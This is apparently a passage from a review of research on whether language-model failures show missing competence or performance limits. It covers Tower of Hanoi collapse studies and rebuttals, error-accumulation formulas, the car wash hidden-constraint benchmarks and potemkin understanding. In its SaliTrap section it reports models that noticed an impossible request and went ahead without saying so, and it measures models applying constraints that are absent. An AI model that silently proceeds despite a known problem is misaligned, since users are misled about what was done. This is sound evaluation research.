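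A comprehension check by Lewis and Mitchell makes counting less convincing as a full explanation. They used Wu's check to ask the models which letter comes before or after a given one in the altered alphabet, and the models were generally accurate. The simplest problems use the alphabet mostly for finding the next letter, although this may be harder for a model in the middle of an analogy. Counting would better explain failures on problems that require finding the letter after next.

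The other result comes from grids of digits with a missing entry that the model must work out. Webb's team invented these puzzles and cited GPT-3's success on them as evidence that it was not copying from its training data. In the original puzzles, the gap was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put it elsewhere, people did as well as before and the models did much worse. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models. With the gap moved, a model can no longer find the answer just by continuing the text from where the grid stops, as next-word prediction trained it to do, but it still does not have to count through a strange alphabet.

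## Puzzles made longer until models fail

Tests with a new alphabet or number base change the rules of a familiar task. Another approach is to keep the rules and make the task longer, so that a model with a general method only has to go on applying it. A team at Apple, including some of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, published a widely reported study of this kind in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles of adjustable size:

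| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *N* actors and their *N* agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
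| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any stack | Roughly proportional to *N* |

A program checked every move. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move counted as failure. The study mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

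### Three ranges of difficulty

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the solution early, then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, usually after trying several wrong solutions. On large puzzles both kinds scored close to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. Giving the models more attempts did not help, as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

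The models at first wrote longer working as the puzzles grew, but their working became shorter near the size at which they failed, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

The team then added a solution procedure to the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Carrying out a procedure should take less computation than discovering one, so the team saw this as a weakness in following logical steps. They conclude that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", which is a missing-competence reading. They also suggest that models did badly on River Crossing because larger examples are rare on the web, which is closer to the distribution-shift reading.

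The result with the supplied procedures is weaker evidence than it looks. The Checker Jumping procedure was a search that tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so following it could take as much work as solving the puzzle unaided. The Tower of Hanoi procedure was the standard method, which the models probably already knew. If they failed because they couldn't carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake, a reminder of the method would not help.

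### How small errors add up

To move *N* disks, a player moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other *N* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, its chance of a perfect solution is

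$$P = p^{\,2^N-1}$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model can therefore know the method and still fail on large puzzles. The decline looks sudden on a graph because each added disk doubles the length of the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the longest task that a model can complete with success rate *s*:

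$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent and every step must be correct, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the achievable task ten times as long.

But a constant error rate does not fit the Apple results well. With ten disks, Claude typically made its first mistake at around move 100, which suggests an accuracy of about 99 per cent per move. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle 73 per cent of the time, yet it was almost perfect. With 12 disks it failed before move 50, although it had made more than 100 correct moves with ten. A constant error rate also explains little about River Crossing, where Claude typically went wrong at about the fourth of 11 moves.

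One possible explanation is that the error rate rises as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named the words one at a time and had the model keep a running total. The best of the small and medium-sized models was nearly perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into a model's record of its earlier answers, its later answers became less accurate. Larger ordinary models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not.

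They also measured how many word values a model could add in a single response with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Addition is less constrained than Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add the numbers in any order, while each move in the puzzle depends on the position before it.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, used Tower of Hanoi itself. They relabelled the disks at random to prevent the use of memorised solutions, supplied a simple rule that determines which disk to move, and asked for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk solution. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens, build up until they tip the output towards a wrong token. If these errors can push the output in *q* directions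 and their typical size grows in proportion to *c*, the accuracy is

$$a(c)=\Pr\!\left[\chi^2_q<\frac{q}{r\,c^2}\right]$$

Here *r* is a noise rate, and χ²_q is the sum of *q* squared random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. For example, if *q* = 2 and a model is right half the time on 100 moves, the formula predicts 94 per cent accuracy on 50 moves and 16 per cent on 200. A constant error rate would give 71 and 25 per cent. A model's accuracy can therefore be nearly perfect on short puzzles and fall steeply on longer ones without any point at which reasoning stops.

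The formula fitted most of their results across eight tasks and three models much better than a constant error rate did. That does not confirm the explanation, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines. The formula also failed completely to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

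### Objections and replies

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its first objection is that models fail because their answers would be too long. The rebuttal's original version assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves at every stage of its reasoning, which would use up its tokens at six or seven disks, close to where models failed.

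Readers pointed out that models do not do this on large puzzles, but write the list of moves only once, at the end. At ten tokens a move, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and a limit of 64,000 is enough for 12 disks. Lawsen corrected the calculation and now argues that models stop early by choice, citing an answer that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that, with eight disks, the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255. An answer that had merely stopped early would have been correct up to where it stopped. This is good evidence against the claim that output length explains the failures in general, though some models may still have cut their working short because they expected a long answer.

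The second objection exposed a serious mistake. With a boat that holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs, but the Apple team had included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. The revised paper leaves them out but still reports a collapse from three pairs upwards. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, so neither a token limit nor an accumulation of rare errors plausibly explains the failures on it.

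Lawsen also objects to scoring that requires every move in the list to be correct. A model that gets 99.99 per cent of tokens right has less than a 37 per cent chance of writing 10,000 without an error. The Apple team replied to a related claim, that randomness in how the model picks tokens causes the collapse. They ran R1 with this randomness switched off, and it did no better. On the eight-disk puzzle its accuracy fell from 18.2 per cent to zero. Randomness is therefore an unlikely cause, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one, and it has many chances to do so over hundreds of moves.

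### The July 2025 replication

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

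The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's complexity, not the length of the output. Their method does make a token limit an unlikely cause. But the model still had to make 255 correct moves in a row to solve the eight-disk puzzle, so compounding errors could explain the result just as well.

River Crossing results were very different once the tests included only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size the Apple team had used for three pairs. So not all reasoning models fail on short River Crossing puzzles. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

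The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires, and comparing the sizes at which models fail on different puzzles provides little evidence about their general ability.

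### One move at a time

If small errors cause the failures in Tower of Hanoi, catching them should make much longer solutions possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. It gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for one move and the resulting position.
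2. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these are more often wrong.
3. It repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the new position to a fresh copy of the model, which sees nothing of the earlier working.

MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Voting is what makes this possible. If each answer is right with probability *p* and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of choosing the right move is at least

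$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

provided that the errors are independent. With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The model's error rate also stayed much the same as the researchers added disks, so individual moves in large puzzles were no harder for it.

This result meets the test for a performance limit, because the failure disappeared once Meyerson's team removed its suspected cause. However, MAKER supplied the strategy and kept track of the position, so its success shows that the model could apply a known rule, but not that it could have worked out a plan.

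Voting is much less effective on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several models the best strategy but no access to code or other tools. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few. Taking more votes on such a move only confirms the wrong answer. LEAD therefore makes the model plan eight moves ahead when its answers disagree, and counts votes from several of these plans. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved at its low reasoning setting.

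| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move at a time | With voting | With planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly all the puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour and none of the shorter ones with 15. Independent errors could not produce that pattern. The difficult moves also differed between models, so they are probably not much harder in themselves. GPT-5.2 could find the right moves when it planned further ahead, which again suggests a performance limit. Nobody has explained why it fails at those positions.

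These solutions are much longer than those the Apple team's models managed, since those models were already failing at 24 moves. The comparison is loose because Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy and split up the task. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better without that help.

### Writing a program instead

Tower of Hanoi is easy for language models when they can write code. Lawsen asked several of the 2025 models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models were nearly always right in a small number of trials, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. By January 2026, Raju and Netrapalli took it for granted that language models can write code for all of their repetitive tasks.

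Shojaee and colleagues do not accept this as evidence of reasoning. They compare it to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software can do them. The teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They add that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model could produce one without working anything out.

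The comparison with the student is not quite fair. A student can use existing software without knowing how to integrate, but someone who *writes* a correct program for Tower of Hanoi has set out a method that works for any number of disks. If that person made a mistake while writing out 1,023 moves by hand, people would not usually say they failed to understand the puzzle. The program is arguably better evidence of competence than the list, which mainly tests accuracy over many moves.

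The point about training data is stronger, because a memorised program shows no more understanding than a memorised list of moves. A fairer test would add an unfamiliar rule to the puzzle, much as Wu and colleagues changed the number base in addition problems, and then run the model's program on puzzles of several sizes. A program that worked would be good evidence that the model had a general method for the new puzzle, even if the model still made mistakes when it wrote out the moves itself.

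## The car wash question and hidden constraints

The best-known language model failure of 2026 came from a question that takes one step of reasoning. On 15 February a Mastodon user wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question doesn't state this hidden constraint, which rules out walking even though the short distance favours it.

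### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports what happened when the AI company Opper put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Opper ran two separate tests:

- With one answer per model, 11 models were right and 42 were wrong.
- With ten answers per model, 5 models were right every time, 15 were right between one and eight times, and 33 were wrong every time.

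A model's single answer was a poor guide to its ten repeated answers. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time but wrong in all ten repeats, and GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time but right in six of ten. Even ten answers leave some doubt, since a model that is right 80 per cent of the time will get all ten right in about one of every nine sets of ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

The data company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 per cent said "drive". Wunderlich writes that people beat 48 of the 53 models. By his own counts, seven models did better than 71.5 per cent, so people beat 46.

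He also concludes that the correct answer is not accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. Jo's experiments contradict this for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It answered "walk" in all 20 trials with the car wash 100 metres away. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of cases. Jo admits that this is a leading question, but it would not have helped a model that didn't know a car must be present to be washed. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, could also tell from the activity inside two open-weight models whether a constraint applied.

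Jo next told Sonnet 4.5 to write down the situation, task, action and result before answering, and it was now right in 17 of 20 trials. In all 17, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the other three as getting the person there. This looks like a performance limit that a change of prompt can remove, but the remedy depends on what else is in the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials when given the same instructions alone, but in only 0 to 30 per cent when they were part of a working product's longer prompt.

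### Selectivity

Jo counted only how often the model's answer was "drive". A model may give that answer because it accounts for the need to bring the car, or because it tends to recommend the more cautious option. Sonar's one right answer was instead based on the argument that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate these cases with minimal pairs. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home, so a model that attends to the constraint should switch to "walk". A model with a cautious habit will still say "drive". Let *p*_A be the probability that a model picks the constraint-heavy action (driving) when the constraint applies, and *p*_R the probability that it picks the same action when the constraint has been removed. Its selectivity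 is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Under-activation, 1 − *p*_A, is the rate at which a model misses a constraint that applies, as in the car wash failure. Over-activation, *p*_R, is the rate at which it acts on a constraint that isn't there.

On the main test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a *p*_A of 1.00 and a *p*_R of 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82. It never missed a constraint, but it behaved as if one applied in 18 per cent of its answers to the versions without one. Its average accuracy over both versions was 91 per cent. It would score 100 per cent on an ordinary test, which asks only questions where the constraint applies. A model that always said "drive" would also score 100 per cent on the ordinary test, but its selectivity would be 0 and its average accuracy over both versions would be 50 per cent.

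### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues first studied seven open-weight models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, whose probabilities they could read directly. They varied the distance *d* to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

$$s(d)=\ln\frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

A positive score favours walking. The comparison case, scored the same way, is a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should determine the answer. If the constraint determined the answer to the car wash question, its score would be negative and roughly the same at every distance.

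All seven car wash curves varied with distance, and each had much the same shape as the model's coffee curve, shifted down by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. It first preferred driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The purpose of the trip influenced the model, but at short range the distance outweighed it.

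GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to prefer driving in all six phrasings of the car wash question at 100 metres. Li and colleagues attribute this to its weak preference for walking in general (it scored only 0.9 for coffee at 10 metres), which a modest downward shift was enough to reverse. Opper's test supports their explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten when it had to give a reason. A preference for driving that grows with distance would not be enough evidence on its own, since someone who understood the constraint might still be surer about driving 5 kilometres than 50 metres.

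Summaries of an earlier version of the paper quote ratios for how much more the distance mattered than the purpose of the trip. In the revised version, the researchers treat these ratios as dependent on the method. For the six models whose answer was "walk", the ratio ranged from 8.7 to 38 when the researchers replaced each phrase with one that meant the opposite, and from 1.2 to 19 when they replaced it with a vaguer one.

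### Five kinds of hidden constraint

The second study tested how common such failures are using the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another model graded the answers. The 14 models averaged 84.2 per cent on the 142 basic questions where a constraint applied, but only 61.5 per cent on presence constraints, where some object has to be at the destination. Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the models.

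HOB can't measure selectivity well, because its versions without the constraint often differ in other ways. So for the third study, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which a small edit removes the constraint. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry. Ten models chose between two labelled actions seven times for each version.

| Hidden constraint | Example | HOB: right when it applies | CORE-100: right when it applies | CORE-100: applied when absent |
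|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | A car can't drive on a flat tyre | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | A gas station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

The last two kinds of constraint caused almost no misses in CORE-100, so some of the errors on HOB may have come from debatable questions, which CORE-100 excludes, or from HOB's looser answer format. Models were weak on presence in both tests, although CORE-100 has only 16 such scenarios. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models said "drive" 46 per cent of the time on average.

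### Results for ten models and the human raters

| Model | *p*_A | *p*_R | Selectivity | *p*_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
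| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

Every model over-applied constraints more often than it missed them, so an ordinary test would overrate all ten and rank Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth. The errors were systematic. In 19 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the constraint-heavy action in both versions, and it did not usually miss the constraint in any scenario. Llama 4 Scout's usual answer was the same for both versions of 58 scenarios, as expected if it lacked the competence. The strongest models switched correctly in 80 to 88 scenarios, so that explanation fits only a minority of their cases.

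Selectivity gives the two kinds of error equal weight, although one is more serious. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash their car, whereas someone who drives there for a gift card still gets the gift card. The "right" answers to the versions without a constraint are the raters' everyday preferences, so a model that chooses the safer option may understand the situation but judge convenience poorly.

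The human selectivity of 0.867 is optimistic. Five people rated each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the action. They then calculated the human score from the same ratings. The rule guarantees a *p*_A of at least 0.8 and a *p*_R of at most 0.2, so selectivity must be at least 0.6. Some raters had also seen earlier drafts of scenarios they rated again. Li and colleagues did not use the models' answers to choose scenarios, so a fair comparison would need new raters. In any case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human score is well within chance error.

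### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

A prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything will raise its score on an ordinary test. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models and compared selectivity with and without each prompt. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a gain that was still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The prompt to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, and R1 was already among the best models.

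A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. The prompt barely changed R1's *p*_A but raised its *p*_R by 0.31, so its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, a drop that an ordinary test would have missed.

The results for GPT-5.4 are harder to explain. When instructed to list conditions, it answered 74.8 per cent of HOB prompts correctly all ten times, up from 65.8 per cent, but its selectivity on CORE-100 fell by 0.04. Greater caution can't explain the gain on HOB, because GPT-5.4 improved both where a constraint applied and where it didn't. The two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues say they cannot attribute the disagreement to any one of these. They tested a single wording of each prompt and did not try Jo's, so a better prompt may exist.

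Automatic grading can hide or create the same errors. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade answers and told it which constraint a scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the scoring program's every time.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that short prompts greatly improve models' scores on SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 requests for something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests are padded with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had already made a model fail, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Since every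 request is impossible, a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They retested four models on cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When they pointed out the trap or asked about the fact on its own, the models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. But in these cases the models had already shown that they knew something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out another 41.1 per cent of the tasks without raising the problem, and those would have been a better test of whether it lacked the knowledge.

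### Other trick questions

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, looked at a wider range of trick questions, with five in each of 20 categories. One asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet connection is down. Eight Claude and GPT models scored between 39.7 per cent (GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) and 80.3 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking). These are the averages for the hardest and easiest categories:

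| Category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unstated physical constraints, as in the car wash question | 40.0% |
| Whether something is visible from a given position | 40.0% |
| Tricks about the scope of a phrase | 50.0% |
| Stereotyped assumptions, such as that a surgeon is a man | 51.7% |
| Social intent | 56.7% |
| Keeping track of states and identities | 80.0% |
| Counting illusions | 81.7% |
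| Growth, as in puzzles about doubling | 95.0% |

Tang suggests that doubling puzzles are easy because the classic examples are common in training data. Tang thinks the hardest categories are those where the usual answer to similar questions is wrong. Both explanations fit the distribution-shift reading, although Tang did not measure how often either kind of question appears in training text.

Extended thinking added only about 3 points overall. It raised GPT-5.4's score on social intent by 26.7 points and lowered its score on everyday physics by the same amount. Tang takes this as evidence that models can overthink, but the samples are too small to support that. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but reports a total of 300 responses per model, which works out to three per question. Each of these two categories would then have 15 answers, and a 26.7-point change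 would be a difference of four answers.

Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but has no formal human scores. Three of the questions never got a correct answer from any model, and without human results there is no way to tell whether those three are hard for models or badly written. The questions also have no matching versions without the hidden constraint, so the scores cannot show whether a model answered correctly because it noticed the constraint or out of habit.

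### Is the question itself odd?

People seldom ask whether to drive to a car wash, because the answer is obvious. A cooperative listener may therefore look for a situation in which the question makes sense, perhaps one where the car is already there. On this view, "walk" is a reasonable reply to a strange question, and the 28.5 per cent of people who gave it were not all careless. *The Car Wash Test*, a Substack essay, uses the same principles of conversation to argue the opposite. If the speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume that the car is with its owner and works, so only driving makes sense.

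In one experiment, Jo told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway. This removed any ambiguity about where the car was, but the model was right in only 6 of 20 trials. In Opper's test, the models that answered wrongly gave reasons such as saving fuel and the short distance, which suggests that few of them had assumed the car was already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 may be an exception, since it advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash.

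The wording does matter, however. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later informal poll, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. In another poll, where the choice was to walk or "take my car", all six models Opper included chose the car. This is slight evidence, with one vote per model, but it agrees with Jo's finding that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded when its description of the task was about the car.

The oddness of one question can't explain the results on CORE-100, where human raters agreed on the answers and models still did worst on presence constraints.

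### Telling a general fix from a specific one

There seem to be no published results for models released after mid-2026. The most recent answer is from Claude Opus 4.8, which chose driving in an Opper poll with a single vote. This is weak evidence of how models handle hidden constraints in general, because the question and its answer have been widely shared online since February and may now be in training data. Opper published its 53-model test four days after the original post, so the models that passed could hardly have learned the answer from that post.

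A few related questions would show what a newer model has learned:

| Question: walk or drive? | Learned the viral answer | Has a cautious habit | Attends to the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the car wash, to wash the car | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| To the car wash, to buy a gift card | Probably drive | Drive | Walk |
| To a tyre shop across the street, for new tyres | Walk | Drive | Drive |
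| To the same shop, to pay a bill | Walk | Drive | Walk |

Claude Opus 4.6 was right on every presence scenario in CORE-100, so its success extends beyond car washes. GPT-5.4 was right on fewer than half of them, and it recommended walking in Opper's *Je doit laver ma voiture*, a French version of the original question. Translations are a useful extra check because a correction learned from English examples may not transfer to other languages. Testing new models would also require new pairs, since Li and colleagues are releasing CORE-100 and developers could train on it.

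## Concepts stated but not applied, and the procedures found inside networks

In Jo's car wash experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not apply the constraint but could usually recognise it when prompted. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues study the same gap in abstract concepts and argue that it undermines the use of human exams to test language models.

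An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, exams can still test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, let an interpretation *f* label every definition or example of a concept as valid or invalid. Write *f\** for the correct interpretation and *F*_h for the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if

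$$f\in F_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore have the right concept. The same inference works for a language model only if the model has no misunderstandings that people don't have. A model that answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of that name.

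### Defining and using 32 concepts

The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. A correct definition served as the keystone, and the models gave one 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to use the concept in three ways:

- In classification, they judged whether an example fitted the concept.
- In generation, they wrote an example under extra conditions, such as including the word "gravity".
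- In editing, they changed an example so that it did or did not fit.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes its first line with its third and its second with its fourth. It then chose "soft" to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", but when asked, it answered that the two words do not rhyme.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled their classification error rates so that guessing would score 100 per cent, but the table shows the rates before doubling.

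| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The reasoning model R1 did only slightly better than V3 at classification, no better at generation and worse at editing, so a lack of computation probably doesn't explain most of these errors. The generation scores are imprecise because each model wrote only one example per concept.

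### Criticisms of the scoring

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling makes errors look more common than they are. But the post overcorrects by halving all three columns, when the paper had doubled only the first. The overall error rate for generation and editing was 40 per cent, not the 20 per cent the post gives.

One of the post's more serious objections is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by also requiring several correct classifications before they credit a model with the concept. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions.

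However, the paper has no human scores on the same tasks. It lists errors that someone who understood the concept would not make, but some of the tasks would be hard for people too. In one, models had to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with all the numbers different and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing). In another, models judged whether Reddit posts showed particular biases, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Without human scores, the error rates cannot show that models misunderstand these concepts in ways that people do not. The rhyme example is better evidence of that, but it is only one case.

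### Disagreeing with its own answers

A model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, or conflicting ideas of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own output in a new conversation and asked whether it fitted the concept. The models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time on average (the paper reports these rates doubled). The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but under 2 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, so conflicting ideas plausibly explain some models' errors but not others'.

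A second test started from exam questions that the model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered them and then graded its own answers. For example, Claude asked how two people are related if "my dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers". It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong. Models also wrote slightly incorrect answers and graded those, to catch any model that approved everything. About 31 per cent of all grades were wrong.

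Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. Calling it a lower bound assumes that every wrong grade comes from a misunderstanding rather than a slip. A model asked for a slightly incorrect answer may also write a correct one by accident, and then grading it correctly counts against the model. o3-mini's rate on this test was 33 per cent, although it had almost never contradicted itself on the first test, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

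### A hidden constraint inside two networks

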